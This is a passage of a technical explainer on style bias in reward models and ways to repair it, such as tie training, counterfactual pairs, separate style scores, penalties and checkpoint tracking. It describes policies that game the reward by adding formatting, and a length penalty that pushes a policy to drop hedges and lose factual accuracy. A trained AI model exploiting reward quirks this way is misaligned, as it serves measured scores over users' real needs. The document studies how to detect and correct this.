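Ratings also come from the same annotators who habitually break near-ties in favour of style. Suppose they rate a near-tie 2 when the styled response wins, because it looks clearly better to them, and 1 when the plain one wins. If styled responses win 75% of near-ties, the scaled loss gives those wins 86% of the weight across near-ties. An auditor should therefore check whether wins for the more styled response get higher ratings before using the ratings as weights.

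### Random and two-way winners

A developer who has identified the near-ties can keep them and replace the annotators' choices, either by picking each winner at random or by entering each pair twice, once with each response as the winner. Both approaches leave the loss function unchanged. Let z be the reward gap between the more styled and the less styled response. The average loss over the two labels is:

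loss = −½ log σ(z) − ½ log σ(−z)

Its slope is:

½[σ(z) − σ(−z)] = ½ tanh(z/2)

The slope is negative when the reward gap z is below zero, positive when z is above zero, and zero only when the two rewards are equal. The loss is therefore lowest at z = 0, where it is log 2, or about 0.69. At z = 2 it is about 1.13.

Together, the two labels reduce the reward model's preference for the list, because the logistic loss penalizes a wrong prediction more than it rewards a right one. When the model favors the list by 0.84, a label that agrees pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.30, while a label that disagrees pushes it down with a strength of 0.70. The average downward push shrinks as the gap closes.

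In the linear model, near-ties with random winners act only on style. Replacing all the annotators' choices on near-ties with random winners in the worked example gives the same weights as dropping those pairs, but keeping them also counteracts leakage and can shift reward from style back to substance. When the example includes both a tie-breaking habit and a correlation between style and substance, random winners raise the substance weight from 1.00 to 1.39. Moya and colleagues found the same effect in a linear simulation. As they added ties, the weights on substance moved about four fifths of the way towards the values they would have had without spurious features.

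Picking winners at random can still produce an uneven split by chance. With 500 coin tosses, the share won by the more styled response has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Entering each pair twice, with each response winning once, removes this error but doubles the number of comparisons to train on. Moya and colleagues warn against labelling every tie in the same direction, which would introduce a new bias.

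A developer may also add new ties and leave the original labels alone, which dilutes the habit without removing it. If the additions make up 30% of the enlarged dataset and each pair differs by one step of style, the style weight falls from 0.84 to about 0.55. The same number of ties with a difference of two steps lowers it to about 0.27. For the simplest case, Moya and colleagues derive an upper limit on the share of the style weight that remains:

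remaining share = αS / (αS + (1 − α)T)

Here α is the original data's share of the enlarged dataset, S is the average squared style difference across the original pairs, and T is the same average across the added ties. For one-step ties, the formula gives 70%, close to the exact 65%.

Choosing the winners of near-ties at random also removes the reward for style that people may be right to like, such as numbered steps in a recipe. A developer who wants to keep some formatting would have to pair lists with lists and plain prose with plain prose, so that near-ties don't differ in that formatting, or reward it separately.

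### Tie training on hotels

Moya and colleagues call adding such pairs "tie training" and tested it on a language model that recommends hotels. They invented the hotels so that they would know exactly which features mattered. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined a hotel's quality. Seven other details, such as street number, building age and number of employees, had no effect on quality but correlated almost perfectly with it in the training data, where better hotels had newer buildings and more staff.

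The researchers used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs in which one hotel was better. The better hotels tended to have newer buildings and more staff. The researchers then tested the model on 2,000 pairs with the same correlation, 2,000 with no correlation, and 2,000 with the correlation reversed.

For tie training, they added pairs of hotels of nearly equal quality, with winners picked at random, until these pairs made up 30% of the data. In what they call informative ties, one hotel had the best possible values for all seven irrelevant details and the other had the worst. In uninformative ties, the details followed quality as before, so the two hotels also had similar details. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which the model chose the better hotel.

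| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Ties, 10% of them informative | 91% | 84% | 82% |
| Ties, 25% of them informative | 89% | 83% | 83% |
| Informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Informative ties raised accuracy by 23 percentage points when the correlation was reversed and did not lower it when the correlation was kept. In a separate experiment, a dataset with 10% ties gave half the improvement of one with 50% ties, so the first ties added helped most.

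The models with ties also trained on about 2,100 more pairs than the model without them, and the researchers didn't test a model with 2,100 extra ordinary pairs instead. Two results suggest that the extra data didn't cause the improvement. Models trained on informative ties did better on the reversed test than models trained on the same number of uninformative ones. And when the researchers trained a small neural network on synthetic data, its accuracy on reversed pairs stayed near 25% as they increased the number of ordinary pairs from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70%, though ties made little difference in the smallest datasets.

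The results with the correlation removed are harder to explain. Uninformative ties gave almost all of the improvement, although under the theory, ties with little contrast in style should have little effect. Moya and colleagues suggest that random labels on nearly equal hotels act as a weak general restraint on the model. Part of the benefit may therefore come from something other than the push against specific features. The 74% baseline also seems wrong, since it is lower than the accuracy for either position of the better hotel (74.5% and 77.8%).

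This experiment shows that tie training can remove a strong, artificial correlation from a small model trained with DPO. It doesn't test a tie-breaking habit, because the labels in the ordinary pairs always followed true quality.

### Choosing which ties to add

Every added pair takes training time, and many ties barely change the reward model. Using the slope derived above, a two-way tie with a reward gap of 2 pushes the gap towards zero with a strength of 0.38, compared with 0.05 for a gap of 0.2. If the model already scores both responses equally, the tie has no effect.

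In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues turn this into a selection rule. The developer trains a model on the ordinary pairs, uses it to score a pool of candidate ties, and keeps those with the largest score gaps in either direction. The developer then trains a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties.

A tie with a large reward gap isn't always useful. Reducing the gap can raise the reward for another spurious feature, because the model readjusts all its weights to keep fitting the ordinary pairs. The researchers prove that, for a log-linear policy and ties whose style differences follow a particular normal distribution, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to z × tanh(z/2), where z is its reward gap. Under those conditions, anyone who can see only the scores does best on average by choosing the ties with the largest gaps. The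 researchers also tried a method that needs more computation, which estimates each tie's effect from the gradients and curvature of the loss. It did about as well as choosing the largest gaps on hotels and worse on a second task.

The second task used pairs of real chatbot responses, one safe and one unsafe, from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The researchers inserted up to eight blue diamond emojis into each response, nearly always giving more to the safe one. To make a tie, they paired a safe response with a copy that had no diamonds. The hotel task was a new version of the earlier one, with each hotel as a separate response, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

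In both tasks, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained on 5,000 ordinary pairs and up to 2,000 ties. The results are averages over three runs, and "random" means that the spurious features were uncorrelated with quality.

| Ties added | Hotels, reversed | Hotels, random | Emojis, reversed | Emojis, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 73.4% | – | 71.1% |
| 500 chosen at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
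| 500 with the largest gaps | 92.1% | 92.9% | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

On the hotel task, 500 selected ties gave nearly the same result as the whole pool. The emoji task needed more ties, and using all 2,000 lowered accuracy on pairs like the training data from 96.1% to 92.6%, because the model no longer relied on a cue that did predict the winner in those pairs.

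A model that had learned to dislike emojis would do well on the reversed pairs, where the unsafe response usually has more of them. In the tests with random features, that dislike would only add noise, because the number of emojis is random. The selected ties improved both scores, so they seem to have weakened the preference for emojis rather than reversed it.

The researchers repeated the experiment once with Qwen3-4B, a model about four times as large. On reversed hotel pairs, accuracy was 62.6% with 500 selected ties and 27.2% with 500 random ones. On emojis, the figures were 71.1% and 63.4%. With only one run, it is unclear how much of these differences is due to chance, but they are in the same direction as those for the smaller model.

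The researchers also tried adding ties to a model that had already been trained, which might save developers time. Extra training with all 2,000 hotel ties raised accuracy on pairs with random features to 86.9%, but the average squared reward gap between tied responses also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8. When a new model was trained on the same data from the original starting point, the average squared gap was 0.48. Better accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a model has stopped rewarding style, and an auditor still needs to test it on counterfactual pairs.

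### When someone misidentifies the ties

In these experiments the researchers knew every hotel's quality and could delete an emoji without changing anything else. With natural data, someone has to decide that two responses are equally good. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address how to construct reliable ties.

Small, unbiased errors do limited harm. Moya and colleagues tested linear models on ties that differed slightly in substance and found that the method still worked as long as the ties differed much more in style. In the worked example, if the auditor misses a tenth of the near-ties, so that they keep their original labels, the style weight is 0.27 when the rest are dropped but only 0.08 when the rest get random winners.

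When the auditor makes the opposite error and mistakes clear pairs for ties, dropping those pairs works better than giving them random winners. If the auditor mistakes a tenth of the clear pairs, random winners lower the right answer's win rate in clear pairs from 80% to 77%, and the substance weight from 1.39 to 1.21. Dropping the same pairs leaves the substance weight at 1.39.

Selecting ties by reward gap makes such mistakes worse, because pairs with a real difference in quality often have large gaps. In the worked example, the original reward model gives a gap of 0.84 to a near-tie and 2.44 to a clear pair whose right answer is also more styled. If 100 pairs of this second kind were among 2,000 supposed ties, all 100 would be among the 500 with the largest gaps, so selecting those 500 would raise the error rate from 5% to 20%. The constructed experiments couldn't show this problem because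 their pools contained no false ties. Anyone using the method on natural data should recheck the selected pairs before training.

A judge who likes style makes a more systematic error. If the judge treats a list as worth a quarter of the difference between a right and a wrong answer, it will call a tie when plain prose beats a list on content by that amount. Training on these pairs with balanced labels pushes their rewards toward equality, and the rewards are equal when the model's style weight is a quarter of its substance weight. The model therefore learns how the judge trades style against substance instead of learning to ignore style. The judge will also miss many true ties, because the list will look better to it when the content is equal.

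The researchers accept that if the best available judge is a careful but imperfect expert, tie training can't produce a reward model less biased than that expert. It can still reduce biases that hurried annotators have and the expert doesn't. In the worked example, lowering the style weight from over half of the substance weight to a quarter would still be an improvement.

Developers can also make ties instead of finding them. They can ask a language model to change a response's presentation without changing its quality, then have people check the result. They can change a single feature if they know which one to correct; otherwise, Moya and colleagues suggest varying several plausible features, such as verbosity and formatting. The tests with counterfactual pairs showed that rewriting introduces its own errors, because longer versions tend to gain content.

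Another method, RRM, pairs two responses written for other prompts and treats them as tied because neither answers the current prompt. This removes the need to judge their quality. Moya and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't cover these pairs, because the two responses usually differ in content as well as style. Training on them could therefore also affect the weights on substance.

### Why not ask which response is slightly better?

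Someone who can examine two responses closely enough to call them equal could perhaps find a small difference between them instead. A correct preference would teach the reward model something about substance, unlike a coin toss, which teaches it nothing. If the slightly better response were the more styled one only half the time, these labels would also counteract a style preference.

The researchers who developed tie training reply that labels on near-ties carry very little information. As two responses approach equal quality, the contribution of each correct label approaches zero. If a careful judge finds the better of two nearly equal responses 55% of the time, each judgment supplies about 0.007 bits of information about substance, roughly a fortieth of what a clear pair supplies. Finding these small differences also takes more work than deciding that no important difference exists.

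The greater risk is that the request brings back the original problem. People are most easily swayed by style when there is little else to go on, so the winners of slight preferences will tend to be the more styled responses. Suppose careful judges re-examine all the near-ties in the worked example and choose the more styled response 55% of the time, for no reason to do with substance. The style weight is then about 0.16. This is much better than the original 0.84, but worse than the zero that comes from picking winners at random, which a judge's taste in style can't affect. For a developer who has already dropped the near-ties, adding them back with these labels would raise the style weight from 0 to 0.16.

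Another option is to build pairs in which the better response is the plainer one. Each of these pairs has a correct label and reduces the style weight more than a tie does. But developers can build them only for features they can name, while a varied set of ties can also reduce preferences that nobody has noticed. Unlike balanced ties, these pairs also keep lowering the style weight after it reaches zero, so too many of them would teach the model to penalize the style, as some newer reward models have come to penalize length.

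## Correcting the reward or the optimization

Developers often cannot relabel the near-ties because the annotators have left or the budget is spent. They can still keep the old labels and add new pairs that counter the preference for a style, remove style from the reward, or constrain the policy trained on that reward.

| Repair | What it changes | What the developer must know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
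| Counterfactual augmentation | Adds pairs in which the styled response loses | Which style to oppose, and how much people like it | Goes on lowering the style weight past the right value |
| Pairing across prompts (RRM) | Adds pairs that include answers to other prompts | Nothing about particular styles | Style can still decide between two on-topic answers |
| Separate or edited scores | Removes a style term from the reward | Which style, and how to measure it | Also removes reward for quality that accompanies the style |
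| Style penalty | Lowers the reward for a style during policy training | Which style, and how much reward to cancel | The policy turns to another rewarded habit |
| Larger KL coefficient or early stopping | Keeps the policy closer to its starting point | When to stop | Gives up improvements in substance too |

### Counterfactual augmentation

After measuring how reward models and people chose between rewritten answers, Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the models to reduce the differences between the models' choices and people's. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the losing response, which they still labeled the loser. They made 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also added some ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs.

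Miscalibration, the share of pairs on which a model and the human majority chose differently, fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. The average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The results for individual features varied widely:

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
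| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Miscalibration clearly fell only for vagueness and jargon. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Either increase could be due to chance, but both make sense because the models had already chosen structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers slightly less often. Training against those features therefore moved the models away from people's choices.

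Adding more such pairs keeps lowering the style weight even after it reaches zero. In the easier case of the worked example, if the new pairs are made from the same mix of near-ties and clear pairs, adding about 390 for every 1,000 original pairs would lower the style weight from 0.84 to zero. Adding 800 would lower it to −0.46, and the model would penalize lists.

A developer should therefore measure people's preferences first and train against only the features that the model weights more heavily than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues came close to this when they trained against length, jargon and vagueness together, but not the other two features. Jargon skew fell from 47.5% to about 23%, near people's 20.9%. Length skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above people's 33.7%. The average score on RewardBench fell by only about 0.9%.

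### Pairing responses across prompts

Counterfactual augmentation works only for styles that a developer can name. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) avoids this limit by using responses written for other prompts. A reward model that scores lists higher whatever the question will also score a list higher when neither response answers the question, and training can correct that without anyone naming lists as the problem.

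For each prompt, the researchers borrow the responses to two other prompts picked at random. The egg question might then have its own two answers, two about mortgages and two about Python. Three rules supply the labels:

- Two answers about eggs keep their original label.
- An answer about eggs beats any answer about mortgages or Python, even if it lost its original comparison.
- Two answers that are both off topic count as a tie, with a target probability of 50%.

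Each original pair yields eight new pairs of the second kind and six of the third. Most are too easy to be useful, so the researchers scored a random half with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its prediction was off by at least 0.2. The training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

Style doesn't predict which response is on topic, so the new pairs dilute any link between style and winning, but they don't remove it, because the original labels are still in the data. A flexible reward model could fit all the new pairs and keep its full preference for lists by rewarding them only in responses that address the prompt. The paper's proof that the augmented data eliminate the influence of such features doesn't rule this out, because it relies only on the new pairs. The new pairs also teach relevance but not correctness, since an answer that recommends twelve minutes beats one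 about mortgages just as easily as an answer that recommends six.

The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose 14 points on difficult chat pairs but fell 4 points on reasoning. The researchers then used several reward models to label data for DPO and tested the resulting policies. ODIN, in the second row, separates length from quality.

| Reward model | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, length-controlled | Average length (characters) |
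|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.27 | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 8.39 | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 8.31 | 52.5% | 1,723 |
| RRM without the ties | 8.44 | 51.7% | 1,722 |

Leaving out the ties made almost no difference, so nearly all the benefit came from pairing on-topic answers with off-topic ones. This result only weakly supports tie training, although off-topic ties are a poor substitute for two equally good answers to the same question.

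RRM also helps when style conflicts with quality, but many errors remain. Liu, Miao and colleagues, who developed *BiasReducer*, fine-tuned five public reward models with a procedure based on RRM, and the models' average accuracy on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench rose from 52.5% to 56.7%.

### Separate scores for quality and style

ODIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits the reward into a quality score and a length score. As *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) explains, developers discard the length score before they train the policy. *From Lists to Emojis* extends the design to bold type and lists. For each pair, training minimizes a loss of this form:

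loss = −log σ[(Q + D)_winner − (Q + D)_loser] + λ × [|corr(Q, n)| − corr(D, n)]

Q is the quality score, D is the style score, and n counts the bold words or list items in a response. The first part fits the sum of the two scores to the annotators' choices. The second part, with strength λ, pushes the correlation between Q and n towards zero and the correlation between D and n towards one.

The next table compares this design with deleting every pair that contains bold type or a list, which removed 57% of the data. The first two columns show how often the model scored the formatted version of a response higher, and the others show its accuracy on parts of RewardBench.

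| Training | Bold | Lists | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Separate scores | 50.5% | 53.0% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Separate scores removed the style preference without the loss of accuracy, but only after an adjustment for rare styles. Fewer than 2% of responses contained bold type, so many training batches had none and the correlation was unstable. In a run that corrected only for bold, accuracy on ordinary chat pairs fell from 98.3% to 84.2%. Grouping the pairs that contained bold, and skipping the correlation term in batches without any, restored accuracy to 98.0%.

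#### Subtracting a fitted term

An approach that takes less compute leaves the reward model unchanged, fits a curve of reward against length, and subtracts it. *Reward Bias Substitution* retested a 2025 version of this method on five reward models. Over all responses to AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, it rose to 0.116. A curve fitted across prompts can partly reflect that some questions need longer answers, rather than a preference for length, whereas best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same question. On school maths problems, the correction lowered one reward model's accuracy by 3.6 points.

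The same tests included a method by Fein and colleagues that removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations. The method improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models and made them worse for the fifth.

*BiasReducer*, from September 2026, is a more recent way to separate style from quality, and it edits only the last layer of the reward model. That layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of the internal state, w·h, plus a constant. For each named attribute, such as length or formatting, the method finds the direction C in which internal states vary with the attribute. It then removes some or all of the part of w that lies along C:

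new w = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

For each attribute, the method chooses the λ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preference pairs within a fixed limit. Given a new set of unlabelled responses, it applies the edits for the attributes that seem to affect the rewards most.

Combining several edits raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench Hard and from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict. Both gains are larger than RRM's. However, a new penalty on style would also raise both scores.

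The results from policy training are more reassuring. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B using GRPO with each reward model. Its average response grew from 274 words to 331 with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the responses at 4.29 out of 10 with the original and 4.53 with the edited one. For a small Llama model, the two ratings were almost identical. The researchers did not have people judge the responses.

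The accuracy budget can also prevent the edit from removing the preference for style. In the easier case of the worked example, the fitted model agrees with the annotators on 76.5% of pairs. A model with no style weight would agree on only 59%, because it has to guess on every near-tie. If the held-out labels come from the same annotators, even a perfect correction would therefore show up as a large drop in measured accuracy.

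All these methods need a list of styles to correct. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, for example, covers five: length, paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks and bold type.

### When a list has earned its reward

Suppose users ask how to poach an egg, and half of the responses are lists. Writing a list helps the language model include every step, so 80% of the lists are complete, compared with 40% of the prose answers. The reward model adds 1.60 for a complete answer. It also adds 0.84 for a list, because the annotators broke near-ties in favor of lists.

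The average reward is then 2.12 for lists and 0.64 for prose answers. A developer who fits reward against format finds a difference of 1.48 and subtracts it from every list. But only 0.84 of that difference came from the tie-breaking habit, and the other 0.64 was reward for including all the steps.

| Response | Original reward | After subtracting 1.48 | After subtracting 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
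| Complete list | 2.44 | 0.96 | 1.60 |
| Complete prose | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Incomplete list | 0.84 | −0.64 | 0 |
| Incomplete prose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The larger subtraction puts a complete list 0.64 below equally complete prose. A list with one more useful tip, worth 0.5, would still score below prose without the tip. At a KL coefficient of 0.1, only about 0.3% of the best policy's complete answers would be lists, down from two thirds. ODIN would have the same problem here. Its quality score has to be uncorrelated with lists, and a score that rewards completeness can meet that condition only by taking 0.64 off every list.

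*Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence of this failure with length. Bu and colleagues found that a two-score design and a balanced dataset each weakened the link between reward and length, but each also more than doubled the error rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

The developer can avoid the mistake by estimating the style term with substance held fixed. Counterfactual pairs would give 0.84 here, as would a regression that includes whether each answer is complete. It is also worth estimating the term separately for questions that call for a list. When Bharadwaj and colleagues labelled their data for structure, they also labelled whether the user wanted a list, but their description of the retraining doesn't mention using that label. Leaving questions where the user wanted a list out of the added pairs would be a simple improvement.

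### Penalties and limits on the policy

A developer who can't change the reward model can subtract a penalty from the reward for each list during policy training. Training then multiplies the odds of a list by exp((style weight − penalty) / β), so the penalty has to match the style weight closely. Suppose the starting policy uses lists in 20% of responses and the style weight is 0.84. At a KL coefficient (β) of 0.1, a penalty of 0.74 would raise the share of responses with lists to 40%, and a penalty of 0.94 would cut it to 8%. At a coefficient of 0.03, the same two penalties would give 88% and 1%.

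A well-chosen penalty can still shift the policy towards another habit. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, subtracted up to 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, and averaged the results over four runs.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

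Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or factual accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. The paper's explanation is that hedges add words and reward models score confident answers higher, so dropping hedges both reduces the penalty and raises the reward. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

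A larger KL coefficient limits how far the policy moves toward any style, including styles nobody has noticed, but it also limits improvements in substance. In the easier case, a right answer shifts the log-odds 1.9 times as much as a list does, whatever the coefficient. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a similar tradeoff for DPO with unreliable labels, where a penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimization also stops the policy from correcting its earlier errors.

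Early stopping can do better, because accuracy often levels off before style does. In the earlier example, training could improve the answers to only 20 of 100 prompts. If longer training has the same effect as a smaller KL coefficient, accuracy rises from 70% to 79% while lists rise from 20% to 57% of responses. Continuing until nearly every response is a list adds less than one more point of accuracy. Stopping when lists reach 57% would avoid much of the extra formatting, but the developer has to measure accuracy during training to know when to stop.

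### Should style count at all?

Researchers disagree about the right target for these repairs. *From Lists to Emojis* holds that an unbiased reward model should score the formatted version of a response higher about half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues want the model to choose a style as often as people do. Their retraining lowered the models' preference for structured answers from about 90% to 80%, which is better by the first standard but worse by the second.

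The argument for letting style count is that it helps readers. People strongly preferred the structured answers in tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, and a reward model that ignored this would train a chatbot to be less useful. Some of the preference for longer answers is also justified, since *Reward Bias Substitution* cites findings that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real information.

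The opposing case, made in *From Lists to Emojis*, is that even a genuine human preference for a format can cause trouble in training, because a policy can add formatting much more easily than it can improve content. Even if annotators used the format only to decide close calls, the policy can learn to add it to nearly every response, including wrong ones.

Both sides could accept style as a tie-breaker that never outweighs correctness. One way to do this is to cap the total reward for style below the smallest difference in substance that matters. With a cap of 0.3, no amount of formatting could make up for the 0.46 that a right answer earns in the harder case. However, the reward model would then predict that lists win 57% of near-ties when they really win 75%. The cap also doesn't prevent a large shift in style. At a KL coefficient of 0.1, a bonus of 0.3 still raises lists from 20% to 83%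 of responses.

Scoring quality and style separately allows a stricter rule for best-of-n selection. The developer first keeps the responses whose quality scores are close to the best, then uses the style score to choose among them. This works only if the quality score is reliable, and the favored style can still become more common than readers would like. To control that, the developer needs a target for how often the policy uses each style on each kind of question.

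### What to track across checkpoints

A good score on a fixed test set can't show that any of these repairs worked. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves this by constructing one reward model and one correction that succeeds with one starting policy, shifts the bias to another feature with a second, and overcorrects with a third, all with identical scores on the fixed test set. The paper surveys 30 published works on such corrections, and none reports enough about the trained policy to distinguish these outcomes. The developer therefore has to examine the policy's own responses, taking the same measurements first on the reference policy and then at every saved checkpoint.

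**Style frequencies.** The developer samples responses to a fixed set of prompts, counts lists, bold type and headings, and measures length, separately for questions that call for a list and questions that don't. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, even if the repair targets only one of them. With 400 prompts, a frequency of 20% has a standard error of 2 percentage points.

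**Human win rates with style held fixed.** People compare each checkpoint's answers with the reference policy's, and can call a tie. Early in training, the developer can use pairs that happen to have the same format and similar length. Once nearly every response from the checkpoint is a list, few such pairs remain, and the developer has to rewrite both answers into one format and check that the content hasn't changed. The difference between this win rate and an ordinary one on the unedited answers estimates how much of the apparent improvement comes from style.

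**Accuracy on checkable tasks.** A program can check the answers to maths and code problems. The set of tasks should also include open factual questions, because the length penalty cut accuracy on those by 15 points while multiple-choice scores stayed level.

The three measurements are most informative together:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Style rises, the other two stay level | The policy is optimizing style | Return to the checkpoint before the rise |
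| Style and the ordinary win rate rise, but not the fixed-style win rate | Judges are rewarding presentation | Don't count the gain as better substance |
| The targeted style falls, another rises, accuracy falls | The repair moved the problem to another feature | Weaken the repair or correct both features |
| Style falls below the human rate on questions that call for it | Overcorrection | Reduce the penalty for those questions |

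These counts cover only habits that someone thought to list. Nobody would have listed goblins before OpenAI's models started mentioning them, so someone should also read a sample of responses from each checkpoint.
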